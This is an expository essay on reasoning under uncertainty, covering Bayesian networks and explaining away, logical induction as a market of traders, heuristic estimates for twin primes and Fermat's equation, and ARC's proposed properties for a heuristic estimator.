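In Darwiche's tables, the alarm goes off with probability 0.99 if there is only a fire, 0.85 if there is only tampering, 0.5 if there are both, and 0.0001 if there is neither. Smoke has probability 0.9 with a fire and 0.01 without one. Suppose also that there is a fire on 1 percent of days and tampering on 2 percent. Over a million days, we would expect these numbers:

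| | All days | Days with an alarm | Days with an alarm and smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire and tampering | 200 | 100 | 90 |
| Fire only | 9,800 | 9,702 | 8,732 |
| Tampering only | 19,800 | 16,830 | 168 |
| Neither | 970,200 | 97 | 1 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 26,729 | 8,991 |

When the alarm goes off, the probability of tampering rises from 2 percent to 63 percent (16,930 of 26,729 days). If we then see smoke, it falls to about 3 percent (258 of 8,991), while the probability of a fire rises from 37 to 98 percent. Smoke makes tampering less likely, although the two are not directly connected, because it is evidence of a fire, and a fire would explain the alarm. Pearl called this explaining away.

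If-then rules that depend only on their own premises can't properly capture how evidence for one cause of an event makes another cause less likely. Suppose we have the rules "an alarm suggests tampering", "an alarm suggests a fire" and "smoke suggests a fire". If the alarm goes off and we then see smoke, we should doubt tampering more, because a fire would explain the alarm. But the rules only strengthen the belief in a fire and leave the belief in tampering unchanged. We could add "a fire suggests no tampering", but that rule would also apply when the alarm is silent and we have no reason to connect the two.

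Chaining rules leads to worse errors. If tampering suggests an alarm with a factor of 0.8 and an alarm suggests a fire with a factor of 0.7, MYCIN multiplies the two and counts tampering as evidence for a fire, with a factor of 0.56. But in the table, a fire is no more likely on days with tampering than on other days. To avoid this mistake, a program has to keep track of why it concluded that the alarm went off, but such rules were meant to be written and applied separately.

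A defeasible system ought to make this revision, and here it follows from ordinary conditional probability without any special rule. In 1991, Charniak compared the place of Bayesian networks in research on uncertainty to that of resolution, the standard method of automated proof, in research on logic.

### What inference costs

The table above lists every case, which is impossible with a hundred variables. In 1988 Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published a method that avoids this, now called the junction tree algorithm. It groups the variables into overlapping clusters and connects the clusters in a tree. In the alarm network the clusters are {smoke, fire}, {fire, tampering, alarm}, {alarm, leaving} and {leaving, report}. The algorithm sums the probabilities in each cluster and passes the totals for each shared variable to the neighboring cluster. After one pass in each direction,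 every cluster has the correct probabilities for its variables.

The computation grows exponentially with the size of the largest cluster, but only in proportion to the number of clusters. A cluster of three variables is easy to handle, but more densely connected networks need larger clusters. In a network that represents an image of 100 by 100 pixels, at least one cluster must contain 101 or more variables, so its table has more than 10^30 entries.

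Cooper, who had helped to test MYCIN's numbers, proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so a fast method for all networks would also solve every problem in NP quickly. He turned a logical formula into a network in which each variable is a coin toss and further nodes compute the formula's "and", "or" and "not". The last node has a probability above zero of being true exactly when some assignment of truth values makes the formula true, so anyone who can compute that probability can decide whether such an assignment exists.

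In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed that approximating conditional probabilities is NP-hard too. Guessing 1/2 every time is never wrong by more than 1/2, and guaranteeing any smaller error is NP-hard. The alarm example shows part of the difficulty. If we simulate random days to estimate how often there is tampering given an alarm and smoke, we have to throw away 991 of every 1,000 days because they don't have both. With twenty observations instead of two, we might never generate a day that matches them all.

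These results concern the worst case. Dagum and Luby later found a random sampling method that is provably fast when no probability in the tables is too close to 0. Other methods, such as loopy belief propagation, work well without a guarantee. Loopy belief propagation passes messages around the original graph as if it were a tree, so it treats messages that arrive by different routes as independent evidence even when they come from the same source. According to Darwiche, it had become the usual choice for densely connected networks in computer vision and in correcting errors in transmitted data. People accept the false independence assumption because the answers are usually good, but nobody has a general way to tell in advance when they will be.

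### Pathfinder

Heckerman, Eric Horvitz and the pathologist Bharat Nathwani developed Pathfinder, a system that helped pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases. It covered more than 60 diseases and about 100 features visible under a microscope. An early version assumed that all the features were independent given the disease, much as MYCIN had done implicitly. A later version used a Bayesian network to represent the dependencies that Nathwani recognized.

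Heckerman and Nathwani compared the two versions on 53 cases in 1992. Nathwani rated from 0 to 10 how well each program's probabilities matched an expert's judgment of the case. The simple version averaged about 8.0 and the network about 8.9. They concluded that the network was at least as accurate as the expert who had supplied its knowledge, and a commercial version went to practicing pathologists. The simple version, which assumed independence, was already useful, and the builders improved it by adding relations where they knew of them.

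### Objects that nobody listed

The probability tables deal with part of the qualification problem. An alarm may fail in a fire because of a dead battery, a cut wire or many other faults, and the 1 percent chance of failure covers them all without listing them. But if we learn that the battery is dead, the network has no variable for recording that. In default logic we could add the fact and a rule about batteries, but in the network someone has to revise the graph and the alarm's table.

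A Bayesian network also has no quantifiers such as "all" or "some". A network that describes one building needs another copy of its variables to describe a second. McCarthy had wanted general sentences that would also cover objects the programmers had never heard of.

Markov logic, which Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos published in 2006, puts weights on sentences of first-order logic. The probability of a possible world is proportional to e raised to the total weight of the true instances of those sentences. If "birds fly" has weight 4.6, each bird that doesn't fly makes a world about 100 times less probable, so a bird we know nothing else about flies with probability 0.99. This is the maximum-entropy treatment of defaults with ordinary numbers in place of infinitesimals. The drawback is that a sentence about any three people has a billion instances in a town of 1,000. The weights are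 also hard to interpret, since the probability that goes with a weight depends on the other sentences and often on the number of objects.

Probabilistic programming lets the user write any program that makes random choices. The program generates possible worlds, and inference finds which runs would have produced what we observed. Such a program can even choose at random how many objects there are. Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth used this approach to detect underground nuclear tests. Their model generates an unknown number of earthquakes and explosions, along with the signals each would send to seismic stations around the world. Probabilistic programming languages restore much of what was lost in the move to Bayesian networks, but no algorithm can compute every conditional probability that their programs define, and in practice users often have to design the inference method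 for their own model.

### Where the independence comes from

The move to Bayesian networks was a defeat for the plan of deriving sound conclusions from general rules and whatever facts were available. The networks did succeed in formalizing something narrower. Given a graph and its tables, the laws of probability determine every answer, and evidence changes exactly the beliefs it should. But a modeler has to supply the graph, as well as the weights that Carnap had wanted to derive from logic.

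Darwiche describes three ways of building a Bayesian network. In the first, a person draws arrows from causes to effects and rarely thinks about independence. This works because people are good at identifying direct causes. The first attempts at the Yale shooting problem lacked this causal knowledge.

The second way is to learn the network from data. To fill in the tables, statisticians often use symmetric Dirichlet priors, so they have to choose a λ, as Carnap did. Learning the graph is harder, because different graphs can imply the same independencies. "Fire → smoke" and "smoke → fire" fit any set of observations equally well, but only the first correctly implies that blowing smoke into a room won't start a fire.

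The third way to build a network is to derive it automatically from a complete description of a system, such as an engineer's diagram of a computer with two cooling fans, either of which can cool it alone. The diagram shows which parts depend on which, but not whether the fans fail independently. If both fans came from the same faulty batch, a network that assumes independence will overestimate the computer's reliability.

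## Can a reasoner assign probabilities to mathematical statements?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about something that is already implied by what we know but that we have not worked out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer that calculates whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even or odd. We can know its program exactly and still be unsure of the output, and we could remove the doubt just by thinking for longer.

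The laws of probability rule out such doubt. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. This follows from the rules of arithmetic, so any statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". "The digit is a 7" must therefore be at least as probable as "1 + 1 = 2", which has probability 1. If the digit is not a 7, "the digit is a 7" must have probability 0. Someone who can't calculate the digit and sensibly gives 7 a probability of 10 percent is breaking the laws of probability.

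Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience, and Carnap's system has it too. Mathematicians had good reasons to believe Fermat's last theorem long before its proof in 1994. But on the standard theory, the theorem had probability 1 all along, so none of those reasons could have made it more probable.

The usual defense of the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. If the bet is on a remote digit of pi, a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can guarantee such a loss for anyone who is unsure of it. The statistician L. J. Savage observed in 1967 that a person asked to bet on such a digit would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

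### Pólya's patterns

In *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954), George Pólya described how mathematicians change their confidence in a conjecture before anyone has a proof. In the basic pattern, A implies B, B turns out to be true, and A becomes more credible. For example, Euler conjectured that the number of faces plus the number of vertices of a solid with flat sides is always two more than the number of edges. A cube fits, since 6 + 8 = 12 + 2. Putting a pyramid on top of the cube as a roof gives 9 faces, 9 vertices and 16 edges, which also fits and makes the conjecture more credible, though still unproved. In another pattern, confirming B raises A's credibility more if B seemed unlikely without A. A conjecture also gains credibility when someone proves an analogous one, and loses some when a statement that would have implied it turns out to be false.

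The first two patterns agree with the laws of probability. If A implies B, then P(A | B) = P(A) / P(B). If A has probability 0.3, verifying B raises it to 0.5 if B had probability 0.6, and to 0.75 if B had probability 0.4. But verifying B raises the probability of A only if B had a probability below 1 beforehand. The count for the roofed cube follows from geometry, so a logically omniscient reasoner would give it probability 1 from the start and learn nothing by counting. Pólya did not assign numbers. He thought that the patterns determine whether a person's confidence should rise or fall, but that the size of the change depends on the person's background.

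In 1950 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested that a person's probabilities need to respect an implication only once the person knows about it. Hacking's rule allows us to give a digit of pi we haven't computed a 10 percent chance of being a 7, but it also allows 90 percent, because it doesn't specify what the probability should be before we find a proof.

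### Probabilities on sentences

Logicians instead asked what a perfect assignment of probabilities to all sentences would look like and whether a program could compute it. In 1964 Haim Gaifman stated what coherence requires. Provable sentences have probability 1, refutable ones have probability 0, and if two sentences exclude each other, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. He also considered what is now called the Gaifman condition, under which the probability that all numbers have some property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers have it.

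In arithmetic, the Gaifman condition requires far more than logical omniscience. For example, if it is true that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, we can verify any single case by calculation. Any finite number of cases together then has probability 1, so the limit, which is the probability of the general statement, is also 1. If the statement is false, a calculation refutes it, and its probability is 0. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) extends this argument to all of arithmetic. Under the Gaifman condition, every true statement has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0, whether or not anyone could prove it. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define the set of true statements, so no formula can define these probabilities and no program can compute them.

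Dropping the Gaifman condition helps only slightly. Mercier and colleagues construct coherent probabilities that a program can approximate with guesses that converge to the right number, but we can never tell how close the current guess is, or even whether it is too high or too low. They also prove that no coherent probabilities for arithmetic are computable. If some were, a program could go through the sentences one at a time and accept either the sentence or its negation, always keeping the joint probability of the accepted sentences positive. The program would then produce a consistent set of sentences that settles every question in arithmetic, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out such a program.

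Gaifman returned to the subject in 2004 with an account of reasoning with limited resources. It requires probabilities to be coherent only within a restricted set of sentences, and only for the implications that the reasoner can establish within that set. A real person could meet this requirement, but many different probability assignments would satisfy it, as with Hacking's proposal.

In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Hutter, Ng and colleagues kept the Gaifman condition and looked for probabilities that also let a reasoner learn general laws. They required a law such as "all ravens are black" to start with a probability above zero as long as it could be true. After n black ravens, the probability of the law is its starting probability divided by the probability that the first n ravens are black. By the Gaifman condition, the divisor falls toward the law's starting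 probability as n grows, so the ratio approaches 1. This solves Carnap's problem with laws, but the construction depends on knowing which sentences could be true, which no program can determine in general. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that no program can even approach these probabilities in the limit.

Demski's own proposal, in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), drops the Gaifman condition. Demski imagines drawing sentences at random, with short ones more likely, and keeping each one that is consistent with the axioms and everything kept so far. The probability of a sentence is the chance that this process keeps it. The resulting probabilities are coherent, and a program can approximate them in the limit. Applying Solomonoff's method to the text of the sentences we accept would instead treat them as strings of symbols, and would leave some probability for the negation of a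 sentence we had just accepted.

These methods handle statistics badly, however. *Results from MIRI's December workshop* describes a case in which we learn that exactly 90 percent of the numbers up to 10^100 have some property, then pick one of them by an arbitrary formula. The probability that it has the property should be about 0.9, but Demski's method gives about 0.5, because "this number has the property" and its negation are both short and both fit the statistic, so the process is about equally likely to draw either one first. Hahn's notes on conditions for a good logical prior list Hutter's proposal as failing the same test.

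### Prices instead of proofs

Garrabrant and his coauthors, mostly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did not require a reasoner's probabilities to be coherent at any particular time. Their reasoner assigns new probabilities every day, and they ask how these should improve. A separate program slowly proves theorems. On day n, for example, it might output every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

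"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 percent. The reasoner has to buy and sell at these prices. A trader is a program that decides each day which shares to buy or sell, and how many, based on the prices so far. The reasoner only has to avoid being exploited by efficiently computable traders, whose running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

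Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Until a proof appears, the trader might lose what it has spent. After that, every share is worth $1, and the trader gains another 50 cents each day forever. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If a proof shows that at least one of two sentences is true, and they cost 20 and 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 and are worth at least $10, even if nobody proves either sentence.

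We value a trader's holdings under every way of labeling sentences true or false that simple propositional logic does not rule out, given the theorems released so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A sequence of prices is called a logical inductor if it meets the logical induction criterion, which is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. This criterion is weaker than the one in the old betting argument, because it allows a bookmaker who happens to know one digit of pi to win a bet, but not to go on winning forever.

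### How the algorithm works

The proof that logical inductors exist gives an algorithm for building one.

1. List all the efficiently computable traders. A program can do this by pairing every possible program with every possible time limit and stopping any program that runs over its limit.
2. Combine them into one large trader, which includes one more trader from the list each day. Each trader appears many times, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and the algorithm scales down any trade that could exceed the budget. Copies further down the list or with larger budgets get smaller weights, so that the possible losses of all the copies together never exceed $2. If any single trader could make unlimited profits, the combination would too.
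3. Each day, set prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, however the sentences turn out. The limit is 1/2^n dollars on day n. These amounts add up to less than $1 over all days, so the combined trader can't exploit the market, and neither can any trader in it.

In the third step, the trades depend on the prices and the prices depend on the trades. Garrabrant and his coauthors avoid circularity by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously as prices change. Suppose we raise the price of every sentence the combined trader wants to buy and lower the price of every sentence it wants to sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. Because the orders change continuously, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays the same under this adjustment. At those prices, the trader buys only sentences that already cost $1 and sells only sentences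 that cost $0, so it can't make a profit. The algorithm tries one set of prices after another until it finds one close enough to these.

Continuity also makes it possible to price sentences that refer to the market itself, such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". Like the sequence in Putnam's diagonal argument, this sentence is constructed to make the prediction wrong. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. When orders change continuously with the price, a stable price exists, and for sentences of this kind it settles close to 50 cents.

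### What a logical inductor learns

The price of each sentence eventually settles. If it kept rising above 60 cents and falling below 40, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The final prices are coherent, with theorems at $1. Coherent probabilities are not computable, so a program can compute each day's prices but can only approach the final ones. A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute ends up with a price strictly between $0 and $1. A logical inductor therefore never becomes certain of a true general law that has no proof, although the Gaifman condition would require it to.

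These results concern the limit, where Demski's method was already coherent. Logical induction has the advantage that its prices often become accurate well before the proofs arrive. Suppose a program can quickly write down an endless list of theorems. For large enough n, the price of the nth theorem is close to $1 by day n, even if the proof won't appear for another million days. Otherwise, a trader could keep making a profit by buying the underpriced theorems and waiting for the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who verified enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting new ones.

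Another theorem covers the digits of pi. Suppose we have an endless list of digits too remote to compute in time, and no efficient method predicts which ones are 7s better than chance. The price of "this digit is a 7" then approaches 10 cents along the list. Each price later moves to $1 or zero, once the digit has been calculated. Hacking's rule only allowed a probability of 10 percent, but here that value follows from the requirement that no trader can exploit the market.

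### The cost of waiting

Nearly all of these guarantees hold only after some unknown number of days. We could replace the prices on the first million days with arbitrary numbers and still have a logical inductor, so we can't use the criterion to judge whether today's price for a particular conjecture is reasonable.

No program can calculate in general how long we have to wait, either. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any level below $1, a day after which the sentence's price would stay above that level if the sentence were a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence of arithmetic is a theorem, which no program can do. We would search for a proof and, at the same time, for a level that the price is still below after the calculated day. One of the searches would always succeed, because the price of a sentence with no proof settles below $1.

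The algorithm is also far too slow to use, since it has to simulate a growing list of traders and search blindly for prices. We can't direct it toward a question that interests us. Its inventors call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", though they hoped it would lead to practical methods, as Solomonoff's equally impractical theory did.

### Trusting an argument without recognizing it

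ARC's objection would apply even to a fast logical inductor. Christiano and colleagues point out that logical inductors learn from how earlier statements turned out. Given a good heuristic argument for a conjecture about primes, a logical inductor would not automatically raise the conjecture's probability. It would eventually learn to rely on such arguments after they had made good predictions, as Hardy learned to trust Ramanujan. But it would do so because of their track record, and not by evaluating whether the argument gives a reason to believe the conclusion.

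The objection is fair, though logical induction is still useful. If there is an efficient way to judge heuristic arguments, some trader on the list already uses it, and in the long run the market's prices can't be so much worse than that trader's judgments that it can exploit them. But nobody knows which trader that is, and the prices don't show why it succeeds. Test runs of a neural network already provide a track record, and ARC wants more than that. Christiano and colleagues think that theories of inductive reasoning may help us decide what to demand of a heuristic estimator but don't provide one.

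Logical induction remains a standard reference. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, presents it as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty. Mercier and colleagues (2026) describe the limits of coherent probabilities more exactly, but they don't address ARC's objection. They leave open how to define a computable probability function that learns logically, and suggest requiring only that a reasoner who has learned A and that A implies B should conclude B. This rule would cover the steps of a proof, but a heuristic argument also contains steps where A makes B likely without implying it, and the rule doesn't determine how much those steps should change a probability.

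## How do mathematicians estimate what they cannot prove?

For about a century, number theorists have estimated things they can't prove, without a formal rule for doing so. For example, they can't prove that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13), but they can estimate how many there are below a billion to within a fraction of a percent.

### Counting twin primes

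By the prime number theorem, a random whole number x up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. For N = 1 billion this is about 1 in 21, and x + 2 has almost the same chance. Christiano and colleagues use the presumption of independence to multiply the two chances, so the probability that both are prime is about 1/(ln N)². We should therefore expect about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes x and x + 2 up to N, or about 2.3 million below a billion.

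This leaves out some obvious relations between x and x + 2. If x is odd, so is x + 2, so both are odd with probability 1/2. Independence would give 1/4, so we double the estimate. Both numbers avoid being multiples of 3 only if x leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. This has probability 1/3, where independence gives 4/9, so we multiply by 3/4. The factor for 5 is 15/16, and the factor for 7 is 35/36. Together, the factors for all primes multiply the estimate by about 1.32.

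If we also allow for primes being more common among smaller numbers, the estimate for pairs below a billion is 3,425,308. The actual number is 3,424,506.

A proof has to rule out every further relation, which is much harder. In September 2026 the statistician Weijie Su, using an OpenAI model, showed that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186. The record had stood at 246 from 2014 until the end of August 2026, and then others lowered it to 188 in the days before Su's announcement. But in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读* (韩, 2026), Su said that a proof of the twin prime conjecture was still far away, because existing methods face an obstacle that better calculation alone won't remove.

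### Two kinds of uncertainty

The same reasoning fails for x and x + 1. Each is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so assuming independence again gives an estimate of N/(ln N)² prime pairs. But one of the two numbers is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. In the calculation above, the factor for the prime 2 would be zero.

Christiano and colleagues use this case to distinguish two reasons why an estimate may be wrong. One is chance. The uncorrected estimate is about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, but we shouldn't be surprised to find none or several. There are four. If we treat the pairs as random events, the chance of finding four or more is about 3 percent with the uncorrected estimate and about 7 percent with the factor of 1.32.

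The other reason is that the estimate is defeasible, since someone may notice a relation that changes it. The probabilities don't include this risk. The expected number of twin primes up to N grows without limit as N grows, so the method gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 1. Before we notice that either x or x + 1 must be even, the method also gives a probability of 1 to the false claim that there are infinitely many primes x for which x + 1 is prime.

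The mathematician Terence Tao stated the underlying rules in 2012. His basic heuristic is that events with no obvious reason to be strongly correlated should behave as if they were independent. His advanced heuristic is that events with a known correlation should be treated as independent once we have accounted for whatever causes it, as we did with the remainders on division by 2, 3 and 5. Bayesian networks rely on conditional independence in the same way, but a modeler draws the graph, whereas under Tao's rules the mathematician decides which correlations are obvious.

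### The primes as a random set

In the 1930s the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér proposed a single model for answering many questions about primes. We build a random set by including each number x with probability 1/ln x, independently of the others. If a statement holds for nearly all such sets, we expect it to hold for the primes.

In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that the model fails for short intervals. Near x = 10^100, an interval of length (ln x)³ contains about 12 million numbers, and the model predicts that about 53,000 of them are prime. The model implies that as x grows, the number of primes in every such interval gets proportionally closer to the prediction. Maier showed that however large x gets, some of these intervals have more primes than predicted and others fewer, by a percentage that does not shrink toward zero.

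The proof uses intervals that start just after a multiple of Q, the product of all primes up to some limit. Whether rQ + j is divisible by one of those primes depends only on j, so the same positions in every such interval are free of small factors. Depending on the interval's length, there are slightly more or slightly fewer of these positions than average. Primes can occur only in these positions, so the surplus or shortage carries over to the primes.

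Mathematicians usually trust Cramér's model only for "global" questions, but Christiano and colleagues point out that nobody has defined which questions those are. It is also unclear which facts about the primes we may add as corrections. If we may add any proven fact and then treat the primes as a random set that fits it, we can reach any conclusion we like. For example, the statement "either the primes up to a million are exactly the ones in the tables, or 10^100 + 1 is prime" is true because the tables are right. But a random set almost never matches the tables, so nearly all the random sets that satisfy the statement contain 10^100 + 1. The model then makes it almost certain that this number is prime, although it is divisible by 73.

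The estimate we get from the presumption of independence also depends on how we describe a prime. A number is prime if no smaller prime divides it, and a given prime p divides a random number with probability 1/p. For a number near a million, multiplying the chances that each prime below a million does not divide it gives about 4 percent. Checking only the primes up to 1,000, the square root of a million, is also sufficient, but multiplying those chances gives about 8 percent. The two descriptions are logically equivalent, and the correct figure is about 7 percent. Christiano and colleagues do derive the density 1/ln x from the presumption, by using the estimated density of smaller primes to estimate the density of larger ones. But we know this answer is right only because of the prime number theorem.

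### Fermat's equation

Fermat's last theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. In 1971 Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam studied what happens when you replace the powers with random numbers of similar density. We can use the same idea to estimate whether a solution exists for a particular n.

For n = 4, about one in 4s^(3/4) of the numbers near s is a fourth power, or one in 4,000 near 10,000. We give a⁴ + b⁴ this chance of being a fourth power. A little arithmetic rules out pairs in which both numbers are below 8, and we can also rule out pairs in which a and b are equal, because twice a fourth power is never a fourth power. The chances for all the remaining pairs add up to 0.028, so the estimated probability of a solution is 2.8 percent. Fermat proved that there are no solutions.

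For n = 3, cubes are common enough to change the result. The chances for all pairs whose larger number is b add up to about 0.3/b, and the sum over all b is infinite. The estimate therefore implies that solutions almost certainly exist, with about four expected among numbers up to a million. In fact there are none. Leonhard Euler's 18th-century argument, which later mathematicians completed, shows that any solution would lead to a smaller one, and so on forever. Positive whole numbers can't keep getting smaller, so the probability drops from nearly 1 to 0.

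Fermat's proof for n = 4 also works by producing ever smaller solutions. The 2.8 percent estimate therefore pointed to the right answer without explaining why it is right, which matters if we want heuristic arguments to explain as well as predict.

In another case the estimate did better than Euler, who conjectured that three fourth powers never add up to a fourth power. Adding up the chances as before, we should expect infinitely many solutions, and roughly one among numbers up to half a million. Noam Elkies published a solution in 1988, and Roger Frye then found the smallest:

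95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

### How good is the record?

Cramér's model correctly predicted at least one major result, the Riemann hypothesis. In a random set of this kind, the number of members up to N differs from the expected number by an amount on the order of √N. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a slightly weaker bound for the actual primes. It was the most famous open problem in mathematics until November 2026, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, proved it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines in the formal language Lean, which independent mathematicians verified with several proof checkers.

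To judge the method more broadly, Christiano and colleagues examined a random sample of the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75 percent of the conjectures, and that an expert could do so for more than 90 percent. Cramér's model would justify about 30 percent, and estimates like the one for Fermat's equation about 6 percent.

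They warn against taking these figures too seriously. Without formal rules for heuristic arguments, they could not guard against their own bias or measure how often an equally convincing argument supports a false conclusion. The second problem seems more serious to me, since the survey started from conjectures that mathematicians already believed, often because of such arguments. A better test would be to write down estimates for open problems and wait for the answers. This has become more practical, since OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in a single night in October 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026).

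A heuristic can also miss a regularity that people can see in the data. Every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and in the long run each group has half the primes. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that the primes with remainder 3 are nearly always ahead, though we might expect the two groups to take turns in the lead. Up to a million there are 39,322 primes with remainder 3 and 39,175 with remainder 1. A lead of 147 would be unremarkable in coin tosses, but the same group is almost always ahead, and the other first takes the lead at 26,861.

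The explanation involves the squares of primes. The two groups balance evenly when each prime counts as 1, the square of each prime counts as 1/2, and higher powers count for less. The square of an odd number leaves a remainder of 1, so the remainder-1 group gets all the squares and has slightly fewer primes to compensate. In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated that the primes with remainder 3 lead about 99.6 percent of the time, on a logarithmic scale. They relied on two unproved assumptions. The first was the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge's proof also covers, according to Yates (2026) in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The second was that the zeros of the functions involved have no unexpected arithmetic relations to one another.

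Mathematicians took more than a century to work out the reason for Chebyshev's bias. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) argues that when mathematicians call a statement probable, they are mainly judging whether there is likely to be a reason for it. He connects this judgment to truth through a "no-miracle" principle, which holds that it would be a miracle if a surprising statement were true for no reason. On this view, we believe that the twin primes never run out because it would be a miracle if they ran out for no reason, and nobody can think of a reason why they would.

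### A conjecture that everyone believed

Mathematicians are also confident in some conjectures because many people have tried and failed to refute them. One example is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. ETH states that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Computer scientists have used ETH to show that many other problems are hard if it is true.

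About two years before ETH was refuted, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch wrote down his reasons for believing it, which he published after the refutation in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Many people had looked for a faster algorithm without success, which he called worth noting but "not mathematical evidence", and he thought none existed. For the more famous conjecture that P ≠ NP, he had the further reason that a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, and he wished he had a similar argument for ETH. His fellow blogger Lance Fortnow had written in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that we couldn't be completely confident of assumptions like the strong form of ETH, but that researchers were unlikely to disprove them soon.

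In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly n log log n / √(log n), which is below cn for any constant c > 0 once n is large enough. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that a simpler refutation followed within about a month. Gasarch had believed ETH and three other hardness assumptions. AI also refuted two of those three and proved the other, the Unique Games Conjecture. P versus NP is still open, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

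Experience with actual formulas could not have revealed the mistake. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

The failure of ETH doesn't count directly against heuristic arguments, because nobody had derived ETH from one. But the twin prime estimate depends partly on the same kind of evidence. We think 1.32 is the complete correction because many good mathematicians have looked for further relations between x and x + 2 and found none that matter. The estimate also has support that ETH never had, because it predicts a number we can compare with the actual count. To make the estimate wrong, a hidden relation would have to leave the count almost unchanged up to a billion and then change it substantially.

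## What is a heuristic estimator, and which requirements remain unmet?

A mathematician estimating the number of twin primes has to decide which relations between x and x + 2 to correct for. A heuristic estimator would be a program that calculates such corrections from the arguments it receives. Christiano and colleagues specified in 2022 what this program should do, and left building it as an open problem.

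A heuristic estimator is modeled on a proof checker, and like a checker it needs a person or another program to supply the arguments. Unlike a checker, it always returns an answer, even with no arguments, and each new argument can change that answer.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of estimating the sum of 20 digits: the sixth decimal digit of the square root of each whole number from 101 to 120. With no arguments, every digit from 0 to 9 is equally likely, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 returns it to 90. After 20 such proofs, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

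### Six properties

Some rules for turning arguments into numbers are unreasonable. Suppose each argument proves that a quantity lies between two bounds, and the estimator returns the midpoint of the tightest bounds. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that we can prove nothing else about them. AB is also 0 or 1, so the estimator gives 1/2, whereas treating A and B as independent would give 1/4. The estimator also gives 1/2 for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these four products is 1, so their sum is 1, but the four estimates add up to 2.

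Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator G should have, where G(X | Π) is the estimate of X given the set of arguments Π.

- Constants: G(c | Π) = c for any constant c.
- Linearity: G(aX + bY | Π) = a G(X | Π) + b G(Y | Π). The midpoint rule violates this.
- Respect for proofs: we can turn any proof that X ≥ 0 into an argument π such that G(X | Π) ≥ 0 whenever Π contains π.
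- Independence of irrelevant arguments: adding an argument that is irrelevant to X doesn't change G(X | Π).
- Invariance to repetition and rearrangement: repeating arguments or changing their order makes no difference.
- Presumption of independence: if Π gives no reason to think that X and Y are related, then G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π) G(Y | Π).

The properties about irrelevant arguments and the presumption of independence are informal, because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "a reason to think that X and Y are related". This is a serious gap, since the estimator should judge what is related to what in place of mathematicians.

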